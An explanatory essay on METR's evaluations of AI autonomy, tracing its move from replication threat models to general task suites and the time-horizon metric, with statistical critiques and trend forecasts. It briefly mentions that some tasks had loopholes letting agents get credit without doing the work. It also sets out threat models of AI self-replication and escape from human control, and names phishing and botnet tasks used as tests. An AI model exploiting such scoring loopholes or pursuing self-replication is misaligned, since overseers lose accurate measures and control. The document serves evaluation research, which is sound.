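# METR's shift from threat-specific tests to general measurement of AI autonomy

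## Why METR moved from threat stories to general tasks

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do without human help. It began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC). According to METR's *Updates*, a list of its announcements, the team announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC and took its present name on 4 December 2023. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists its published evaluations by date, starting with those of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in March 2023. METR has partnered with the developers on some of its evaluations but not others, and it takes no payment for the work.

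METR based its early tests on specific catastrophe scenarios, mainly one in which an AI copies itself and escapes human control. From the end of 2023, it relied increasingly on broad sets of technical tasks that weren't tied to any one scenario. In March 2025, it introduced a common measure for these tasks called the time horizon, which is the time humans need to complete tasks that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing.

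A *threat model* is a specific account of how an AI system could cause serious harm, including what it would have to do to cause it. METR uses *evaluation* to mean an experiment that gives evidence about such an account. Beth Barnes, METR's founder and in 2024 its head of research, compared evaluations with ordinary benchmarks in a July 2024 podcast interview, Daniel Filan's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*. She said that a benchmark is usually a data set with a score at the end, while an evaluation is a whole procedure that covers how to prepare the model, which spurious failures to fix first and how much a given result would prove.

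METR tests *agents*. An agent is an AI model together with a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools such as a command line and runs it step by step. *Elicitation* is the work of getting the model to show what it can do, through better prompts, a better scaffold or further training. Models often fail for trivial reasons, such as an unfamiliar text format, and a tester who stops there will mistake the failure for inability. Barnes's rule is to tune the agent on one set of tasks and score it on another.

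### From a story to a task

The method that Barnes described to Filan works backwards from the harm. It starts with a threat story, such as autonomous replication, in which an AI system finds money and computers for itself and spreads copies that nobody can easily shut down. The next step is to list the activities the story involves. The system would need servers able to run a large model, and it might have to rent them from criminal groups while a government tried to stop it. Testers then turn each activity into a task that runs on a computer under the same conditions every time. This step loses a good deal of realism, because testers cannot let a model deal with actual criminals. The most faithful tasks that remain might still take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars in computing, so the last step is to find cheaper proxies. These could be shorter tasks in larger numbers, or a data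 set of single decisions in which the model has to recognise the right next move. A score on the proxies is evidence about the catastrophe only as far as every step from the story to the proxies is sound.

Barnes picked replication to find the earliest point at which a model could do great damage without being limited by particular humans, not because it seemed the most likely catastrophe. A system that can gather resources and pass messages between its copies should reach that point before one that has to work under supervision. There was also a second reason, which I think is better for a testing organisation.

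Once a model can replicate or improve itself, testers can no longer set an upper limit on its other abilities. It could spend more money and make more attempts to draw out its own skills than any evaluator had, and might find a way to make a biological weapon that the evaluator had missed.

ARC Evals applied the method in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), which named the cluster of abilities "autonomous replication and adaptation". The team built four simple agents and tested them on 12 tasks. One easy task was searching a file system for a password, while the hard ones included setting up an open-source language model on a new server and running a phishing attack on a named person. The agents completed only the easiest tasks and made some progress on the harder ones. ARC Evals called the work a pilot study and concluded that the results gave no good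 assurance that the next generation of models would lack these abilities, and that further training might make even the existing models much more competent.

### Where the chain is weak

The 12 tasks did not show how far the agents were from being dangerous. One ARC Evals researcher tried to settle this in *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, a personal proposal for a danger threshold and a list of tasks to test for it. The researcher asked readers whether the tasks came too early or too late, but there was no agreed way to tell.

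One problem is that testers can't easily know in advance which ability is holding a model back. If they knew, they could track that ability alone and not worry until it changed. Barnes told Filan that people are poor at identifying the hard part of a task, and that convenience makes them worse at it, since the questions that are easy to collect and label tend to be the ones models learn first. Intuitions from human tests can also mislead. For example, a medical exam predicts fairly well how good a doctor a person will be, but it is a much worse predictor for a model. Benchmarks therefore *saturate*: the best models pass nearly everything, so the scores no longer distinguish them, even though the models may still be unable to do the real work the benchmark stood for.

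In early work on GPT-4, the testers expected web browsing to improve soon, so a human operated the browser, clicking where the model directed. They corrected some other errors by hand. The model then failed at the next obstacle. This gave a useful rough upper bound on the model's abilities. But if every task in a suite had failed at browsing, the suite would have yielded almost no information, and its results might have jumped from failure to success after one small fix.

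Tasks that closely resemble a threat also have practical problems. They may need simulated victims or rare expertise, and a model may refuse them because they look criminal, which leaves the tester unsure whether the model could have done them.

METR's *Bounty*, a December 2023 call for new tasks, gives the most important reason for using general tasks. It argues that an agent able to carry out expert projects lasting several days, in software, security, research and business, would be hard to declare safe "just by ruling out specific threat stories". This seems right, because testers can only list the threats they imagine, and an agent with that much general competence could do harm in ways nobody had written down. A low score across a wide range of work is evidence against some of those unlisted threats too. A high score is much less useful, since it does not identify which harm to expect.

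### Ordinary tasks on one scale

METR therefore used the bounty to ask for tasks that would take a professional more than two hours, and ideally more than 20 for some. It preferred natural jobs, such as getting a model to run on a particular server, to elaborate scenarios in which the agent has to blackmail someone. It wanted much of the difficulty to come from ordinary problems such as broken software installations and messy data. It also wanted agents to get stuck in different places on different tasks, and difficulty to rise evenly, so that gradual progress would produce gradual gains in scores. Tasks relevant to a threat model could earn a bonus, but relevance was not required. By the time the programme closed in November 2024, METR had paid over $100,000.

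In March 2024 METR released a first task suite, a fixed collection of tasks on which every agent runs, together with an example protocol for scoring. The protocol sorted tasks by how long they take a skilled person:

| Level | Human time | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–4 minutes | Very quick research or coding questions |
| 1 | 4–15 minutes | Small debugging problems, simple programs |
| 2 | 15–60 minutes | Repairs to a Linux server |
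| 3 | 1–4 hours | A phishing site with a plausible domain and login page |
| 4 | 4–16 hours | Replication of a machine-learning paper |
| 5 | 16–64 hours | A search for duplicate payments across currencies and time zones |
| 6 | 64–256 hours | A worm that turns a vulnerable network into a botnet |

Each level covers tasks four times as long as the one below. METR averaged an agent's success rate within each level and added the averages to get a total score, L. The formula H = 4^L / 60 converts L into a "horizon" in hours. Suppose an agent always succeeds at level 0, succeeds 94% of the time at level 1, 80% at level 2, 50% at level 3 and 10% at level 4, and never succeeds at higher levels. Its total is about 3.3 and its horizon is 1.7 hours. Because every level carries the same weight, adding a batch of hard or easy tasks to one level should not change the expected score, so METR could improve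 the suite without changing its thresholds.

The averaging can hide unusual patterns of performance. In one of METR's invented examples, an agent failed 30% of tasks lasting a few minutes but completed 20% of month-long ones. The agent's average was 2.8 hours, a number METR advised against trusting.

METR chose to measure tasks by how long they take people because human time can be measured fairly objectively and allows a comparison of cost between a person and a machine. There were also two reasons to expect models to find longer tasks harder. If an agent has some chance of a fatal mistake at every step, more steps mean more failures. Longer tasks also cost more to collect as training data, so models will have practised on fewer of them. But METR conceded in the same document that hours of human work are "not a great metric" of difficulty for models or of dangerous ability.

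METR wanted the scale to give advance warning. A company about to start a large training run needs to know how far its current model is from a dangerous level, and how much closer the new run or better elicitation might bring it. Barnes called this the need for a good y-axis, one that extends to dangerous levels and whose steps mean the same thing along its whole length. A list of passed and failed replication tasks does not provide such a scale.

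METR still needed threat models to set a danger threshold on the general scale, because someone has to argue what score the weakest dangerous agent would get. METR offered only one figure, a horizon of one hour, which it described as very conservative. Below that, an agent seemed unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm, even after a fourfold increase in training scale. In a talk later that year, *METR Updates & Research Directions*, Barnes was fairly relaxed about any model that could not do what a human does in a day, and thought the same probably held for weeks. The two statements apply different standards of caution, but the gap between an hour and several weeks still shows how much the threshold depended on judgement.

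### AI research and the common unit

Meanwhile METR was building a second, much narrower set of tests, on AI research and development. It advertised for engineers to work on them in May 2024, and by September it was reporting results for OpenAI's o1-preview on separate "autonomy and AI R&D task suites". The research tasks became RE-Bench, which METR published in November 2024.

METR chose AI research as the subject of RE-Bench because a model able to speed it up could bring every other danger forward. Barnes was not sure that this counted as a threat model, and saw it more as part of working out how much safety margin to leave. Either way, the choice was based on danger, so METR's testing did not simply become broader over time. Like the general suite, RE-Bench compared models directly with people. Barnes's talk mentioned 44 days of expert work on the tasks, and it also showed how much such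 comparisons depend on the set-up. Given one long attempt, the agents started fast and then levelled off, while the humans kept improving. When METR split the same time into half-hour attempts and kept the best result, the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far better. Taking the best of several attempts is a fair test of work where failure does no harm and success is easy to check, but Barnes did not know how much real work is like that.

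In March 2025, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put RE-Bench, the general tasks and a set of very short ones on a single scale, based on how long they take humans. They repeated the familiar criticisms that existing benchmarks use artificial tasks and saturate ever faster. They added that designers often pick problems because current models fail them, which biases any comparison with humans. Their main complaint was that existing benchmarks can't measure the distance between models from different years. A test hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, is hopeless for GPT-2, from 2019, and a test on which GPT-2 scores some points is trivial for Claude. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) added that the new unit might help explain why models beat experts on many benchmarks and yet did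 not reliably take over parts of people's daily work.

### How much of a shift it was

"Shift" fairly describes the change in METR's order of work. In 2023, METR chose which tasks to build by starting from a threat. By 2025, it built the tasks first, and threat models were mostly used to interpret the score. The word is misleading as a description of METR's purpose, and the dates do not line up neatly either, since Barnes's account of the threat-first method came seven months after the bounty had asked for general tasks.

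METR still wanted tasks more closely tied to threats. It acknowledged in *Resources*, the March 2024 page that introduced the suite, that the existing tasks were "not that closely tied to particular threat models". In its protocol from the same month, METR anticipated separate scores for different kinds of risk. It published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024, and its archive for that year lists the post just before the RE-Bench announcement.

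METR's publications also continued to refer to dangerous capabilities. Its January 2025 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 still described a suite of 77 tasks in terms of replication and cyberattack. Two weeks later, METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) used "general autonomy tasks" to judge the model's "dangerous autonomous capabilities", and found them about level with those of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Kwa and colleagues opened the time-horizon paper by mentioning weapons development and self-replication. In late 2025, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) still stated that the capability work aimed to find better predictors of abilities that could lead to a loss of control.

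Whether a general score can serve that purpose depends on how closely performance on tasks built for one threat tracks performance on tasks built for another, which Barnes raised with Filan as an open question. Perhaps most of these tasks measure the same basic competence, in which case tailoring them to a threat story would hardly matter. METR leaned toward this view in its protocol, reasoning that the first dangerous autonomous models would probably be quite general. It also acknowledged that general tasks would miss a model that was extraordinarily persuasive but had little skill with computers.

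## How the time horizon is computed

Kwa and colleagues replaced the levels of METR's 2024 protocol with a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success on a task from the time a skilled person needs to complete it. To fit the curve, they timed people on 170 tasks and ran each agent on the same tasks. They read the agent's time horizon off the curve.

### The tasks

The March 2025 task suite, TH1, combined three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven AI research problems, each rated at eight hours. The other 66 tasks, which METR called software atomic actions (SWAA), were new. Each is a single step that takes a person one to 30 seconds.

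| Human time | Example |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing financial trades 30 times faster by writing custom graphics-processor code |

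METR needed the very short SWAA tasks to measure old models. GPT-3 failed every task in HCAST and RE-Bench but passed 65% of SWAA. The people who wrote the SWAA tasks did so before running any model on them, so they could not favour questions that suited or defeated a particular system. TH1 still had few tasks between the longest SWAA questions and HCAST's four-minute problems, which made horizons in that range hard to measure.

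### Timing people

METR collected just over 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The baseliners were professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They knew the field but not the project, so their times are closer to a new contractor's than to a maintainer's. On HCAST, they worked in the same computing environment as the agents while METR recorded their screens. They earned bonuses there for succeeding and for beating other baseliners' times.

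A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it predicted the agents' results better. For 21 HCAST tasks without usable timings, researchers estimated the length from similar tasks and informal trial runs.

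METR handled the other two collections, RE-Bench and SWAA, differently. RE-Bench baseliners had a fixed eight hours to score as high as they could, so METR rated every task at eight hours. It set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. METR's own staff timed the SWAA tasks in a purpose-built web app, because the usual set-up adds several seconds or more to every attempt.

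The most questionable step is leaving out failed human attempts. On HCAST and RE-Bench, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. If one person finishes a task in three hours and another gives up after six, METR records three hours. This makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially the longest ones, many of which baseliners failed more than half the time. Kwa and colleagues defended the choice partly on the grounds that their pay scheme let people earn more by guessing or quitting early and moving on to another task.

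They also calculated a time horizon for the baseliners, using the same method as for the agents. It came to about 1.5 hours, even though METR had paid people for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues considered this figure artificially low, again because of the pay scheme, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, had already overtaken the baseliners.

### From runs to a curve

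Each agent attempted each task about eight times. METR used general-purpose scaffolds that gave the models Python and a command line, with no prompts written for particular tasks. A program scored each attempt, and METR converted the scores to pass or fail. To pass an HCAST task, an agent had to reach the same target score as the baseliners.

Kwa and colleagues also tried keeping the partial scores, which gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of nearly two hours. They thought this was too high, because averaging half marks is easier than matching a person half the time.

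Some tasks are close variants of each other, such as crosswords of different sizes. An agent that can make one crossword can probably make the others, so its results on them are not independent evidence. METR groups such tasks into families and gives each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n. In a family of 16 crosswords, each would have a weight of 1/4, and together they would count as much as four unrelated tasks.

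The model for an agent's chance of completing a task is:

p = σ((log h − log t)·β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the task's human time. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, large positive numbers become nearly 100% and large negative numbers become nearly 0%. The agent's 50% time horizon is h. When t equals h, the difference between the logarithms is zero, so p is 50%. The slope, β, determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the agent's actual passes and failures most probable.

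The method adapts item response theory, a set of statistical techniques for analysing tests. Test designers normally estimate a question's difficulty from who gets it right. Kwa and colleagues instead set each task's difficulty in advance, based on how long it takes humans, so they could express an agent's ability in minutes. Because the difficulties are fixed, testing a new agent does not change the horizons of earlier ones.

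Suppose a hypothetical agent has h = 60 minutes and β = 0.6, and the logarithms are base 2. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the agent's horizon, so log h − log t is −2. Multiplying by 0.6 gives −1.2, and σ(−1.2) is about 0.23, so the agent should complete about 23% of four-hour tasks. By the same calculation, it should complete about 77% of 15-minute tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks.

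The 80% horizon comes from running the calculation backwards. The logistic curve reaches 0.8 when x is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task has to be 2.31 doublings shorter than an hour, which is about 12 minutes. (With natural logarithms, the same curve would have a β of about 0.87, so slopes from different analyses need converting before anyone compares them.)

This fivefold gap is typical. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. So a model that sometimes completes an hour-long task can be unreliable on 15-minute tasks.

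The 80% horizon is less informative than it looks, however, because the same two fitted numbers determine both horizons. In a January note, *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, METR (2026) pointed out that if an agent gets better at the long tasks it usually fails, the fitted curve can become flatter, which lowers its 80% horizon. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

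### Two misreadings

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for a task, not the time an agent can run. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its measurements, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look fewer things up. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

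An agent's chance of success varies among tasks as long as its horizon, so it isn't 50% on every one. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that an AI's repeated runs on a task all ended the same way 83% of the time. If the runs were independent, with the success rates that the standard curve predicts, this would have happened about 60% of the time.

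The difference matters to anyone who plans to retry failed tasks. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would produce at least one success on 98% of tasks. With GPT-5, repeated attempts all failed on about a third of them. Much of the uncertainty in "50%" is about which tasks an agent can do, so an employer who knows the particular task may be able to predict the outcome much better than they could from the horizon.

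### Does difficulty rise steadily with human time?

The formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption with results for 26 AIs on TH1.1, the suite of 228 tasks that METR (2026) introduced in *Time Horizon 1.1*. They replaced the straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve that was the same for all the AIs.

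The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, where tasks that took people much longer were not much harder for AI. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

METR's recordings of its baseliners suggest a partial explanation. In a sample of 50, people working on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This lengthens the task but doesn't necessarily make it much harder for an agent.

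To test the flexible curve, Nguyen and Fithian fitted it to some families of tasks and predicted the results on others. It did better than a version of METR's model on all 12 of their measures, although some of the differences were within the margin of error. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era, and some of their revised horizons fell outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. The two curves were almost the same for the strongest AIs, so the flexible curve mostly corrects the older part of METR's chart.

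Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's ability as a single number, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons matched METR's less closely. METR's chart may therefore track ability well even where its figures in minutes are inaccurate.

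### The slope and the March 2026 correction

The best agents pass most of the tasks in the suite, so few results show where their success rate falls to 50%. Their horizons therefore depend heavily on the slope of the curve. If an agent completes 80% of two-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is 9.9 hours with a slope of 0.6 and 13.7 hours with a slope of 0.5.

A mistake in METR's code had been making the slopes too shallow, as Alexander Barry explained in a March 2026 note for METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. The code included regularization, a penalty on large parameter values that statisticians often use to stop a model from fitting noise. The penalty grew with the square of β, so it favoured flatter curves. This tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models, raise those of strong ones, and lower 80% horizons for all models. METR corrected the mistake on 3 March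 2026, and the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

The correction did not solve the wider problem with slopes. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them, and these failures push the fit towards a shallower slope. Barry demonstrated this with Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon METR had measured. Changing its failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine, even though its results were now strictly better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

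Barry tried 11 other ways of fitting the data. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The method that best predicted results on unseen families was a simpler version of METR's that gave every model's logistic curve the same slope.

In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) made a more severe criticism of the 80% horizons. He argued that they are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. The later analyses are evidence against so large a correction. Most of Barry's alternatives gave a longer 80% horizon. One of Nguyen and Fithian's models allows for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length, and its curves for the strongest AIs are nearly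 the same as the standard ones.

The choice of tasks probably matters more than the choice of curve. Barry considered it the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving those tasks out reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from the model's high scores on a few RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems, and Barry thought the scores were legitimate.

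METR's confidence intervals allow for this. METR repeatedly draws random samples of task families, tasks and runs from its data, refits the curve each time, and measures how much the horizon changes. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

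### Errors in the human times

Those intervals don't account for error in each task's human time. Barry estimated that 80% of individual baseliners' times are within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. When task times are noisy, the longest ones are likely to be overestimates, since some are among the longest only because of error. This would inflate the horizons of the best models.

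Barry tried to measure the effect by adding more noise to the human times, observing how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. The results suggested that Opus 4.6's 50% horizon should be 25–40% lower. Barry had little confidence in the size of this correction and could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent models' horizons by only 10–15%.

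Including failed human attempts has the opposite effect. It raised horizons by 28–47% in a reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

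Such errors have much less effect on the doubling time, which Kwa and colleagues reported as about seven months for 2019–2025. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time were too short by a factor of 2.3, every model's horizon would be too short by the same factor, and the rate of growth would be unchanged. Kwa and colleagues were also more confident in the trend than in any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' horizons together.

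An error that affected long tasks more than short ones would change the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger baseliners, and asked METR for the data. If METR had assigned tasks this way, the harder tasks would appear too short compared with the easier ones. The newest models' horizons would then be underestimates, and the true growth would be faster than METR reported.

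## What the trend shows and how the task suite was outgrown

The 50% time horizon rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues plotted the best models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates and fitted a straight line. Its slope corresponds to a doubling every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

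That interval is much narrower than the ones for individual models. On TH1, GPT-5's horizon could have been half or twice the estimate. The doubling time is less sensitive to such errors because the trend spans nearly 12 doublings, from two seconds to 110 minutes. If o3's true horizon were twice as long as METR's estimate, there would be one more doubling in the same six years, and the doubling time would be about 8% shorter. Over a shorter period with only three doublings, the same error would shorten the doubling time by a quarter.

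An exponential curve also fitted the 2019–2025 data much better than linear growth or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a particular date. METR doesn't fit a curve that eventually levels off, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data could put the ceiling almost anywhere. The exponential's good fit is therefore weak evidence about how long the growth will last.

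Kwa and colleagues extended the trend line and predicted that, if their results carried over to real software work, AI would be able to do many software tasks that take a person a month within five years. A working month is about 167 hours, or six and a half doublings from o3's horizon. At 207 days per doubling, AI would reach that level around the end of 2028. At 131 days, which METR later estimated for models since 2023, it would do so by the summer of 2027.

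In July 2025, METR applied the method to existing benchmarks in other fields. In mathematics, science questions and programming, horizons were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. Models operating a computer through its screen had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, but these were growing at similar rates. Self-driving improved much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. Exponential growth therefore isn't limited to METR's tasks, but a two-hour horizon means little unless we know the field. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

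### TH1.1 and the faster trend

In January 2026, METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1. It added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and updated 53. Many of the tasks it removed or changed had confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes that let an agent get credit without doing the work.

| | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Those long tasks that METR timed with people | 6 | 5 |
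| Doubling time, 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time, 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time, 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The 2019 figure for TH1.1 hides the change, because METR reused the oldest models' TH1 results instead of rerunning them. From 2023 onwards, the new suite made growth look considerably faster, because it lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4, an earlier model, by 35% and 57%, and raised those of the later models GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%.

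METR had also moved its tests to different software, but this made little difference. On the new suite, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. For example, if the short tasks became harder for their length and the long ones easier, weak models would get shorter horizons and strong models longer ones.

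The January changes affected old and new models differently, which weakens the case for trusting the trend more than any single horizon. The new doubling time was still within TH1's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. As METR acknowledged, this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites shared most of their tasks.

### Saturation

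The larger suite narrowed the uncertainty for a while. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times METR's estimate on TH1 and 2.3 times on TH1.1. In February METR measured Opus 4.6, which had come out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with an upper limit of 66 hours, more than five times the estimate.

Opus 4.6 failed too few tasks for METR to set a useful upper limit. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the task suite as nearly saturated. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

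Outsiders had seen the problem too. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, written before the Mythos result came out, called for tasks lasting from 16 hours to five days and criticized METR for not testing models in Claude Code or Codex, the coding tools that many programmers use. METR now lists both on its page among the scaffolds it chooses from.

Longer tasks are expensive to time. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. That is more human time than METR collected for all of TH1. A tester can avoid this cost by estimating task lengths, but the resulting horizons depend on those estimates.

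### TH2 and the tests of judgment

In November 2026, METR published results from TH2, a new suite with much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. The paper estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

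Press coverage made the change in pace hard to judge. The original chart's doubling time was about seven months, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gave it as four, which is closer to TH1.1's post-2023 figure. The new figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is just inside TH1.1's interval of 107 to 161 days. The November results are therefore good evidence that the faster pace of recent years has continued, but much weaker evidence that it has increased again.

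A doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by about ten each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about TH1.1, had already estimated recent growth at tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts, and expected growth to slow once this training used a large share of computing budgets. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, but the prediction also covered 2027.

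Some reports said that AI could now do a work week of human labour. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) traced this claim to an article in The Information about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The week refers to how long the work would take a person, and it somewhat overstates METR's result of 27 hours, which is about three and a half eight-hour days.

Even the 27-hour figure is less certain than it looks, because most of TH2's human times are estimates. If METR's staff tend to overestimate the time long jobs take, every horizon measured on those jobs will be too high.

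The November report also included a few tasks that require judgment, chosen for their relevance to automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

None of the designs was good enough for METR to use, but METR rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task. A year earlier, it had rated every model "clearly below the bar". Newsroom America reported only that none of the designs was useful, which understates the models' progress.

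The gap probably exists because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it often can in programming and mathematics. Nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice. This also makes testing difficult, and METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that tasks requiring judgment are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". METR has few of these tasks and uses ratings instead of the time humans take, so it can't draw a trend line for judgment like the one for software.

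### Could training on similar tasks move the plot?

The essay *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that few of METR's tasks are close in length to the best models' horizons. Training a model on similar tasks could therefore raise its horizon noticeably without making it much better at anything else. Developers could do this without intending to cheat, since they have good commercial reasons to train models on programming and security problems.

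The change from TH1 to TH1.1 partly tests whether recent models did well mainly because their training resembled the old tasks. If so, adding new tasks should have lowered their horizons, but the horizons of all five 2025 models that METR reran rose by 7% to 55%. The test is only partial because every new task came from HCAST, the collection that already supplied more than half of TH1, so training for that general style of task would have helped with the new tasks too.

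The long-run trend is harder to explain this way because it began years before METR had a chart that anyone could try to improve. The objection is more serious for the latest models. Their weaker results on the judgment tasks would be expected if training had favoured work that a computer can mark, although judgment may simply be harder. Tests on real work give more direct evidence of how far the gains carry over.

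### Does steady doubling mean steady progress?

Barnes had wanted a scale whose steps mean the same thing along its whole length. Gregory Lewis argued in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (August 2026) that benchmarks don't provide one. A higher score usually indicates a more capable model, but it doesn't show how much more capable. For scientific breakthroughs, for example, any success rate above zero would transform the world, and later improvements would matter much less. Lewis concluded that if scores only rank models, they can't show how fast AI is progressing or whether progress is speeding up.

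This objection applies only partly to the time horizon, because hours of human work are a real quantity. One can meaningfully ask when an agent will complete half of a set of month-long tasks, and the trend is evidence about the date even if nobody can define a unit of ability.

The objection is much stronger against claims about acceleration. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. On TH1.1, the original GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of an hour. Much of the growth between them was therefore in a range where small gains in ability add many minutes to the horizon, so the doubling time since 2023 probably exaggerates how fast ability grew in the first part of that period.

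This can't explain the growth since early 2025, when the best models were already past that range. On TH1.1 tasks longer than 30 minutes, each doubling of human time adds roughly the same amount of difficulty. This pattern may or may not hold for the much longer tasks in TH2, and Nguyen and Fithian recommended checking it again whenever a suite adds longer tasks.

### A forecast from the trend

On 14 January 2026, Cotra used the trend to predict the longest 50% horizon any model would have on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. The best model then was Opus 4.5, at about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster, and gave a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Using only the post-2023 doubling time of 131 days would have given a forecast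 of about 35 hours.

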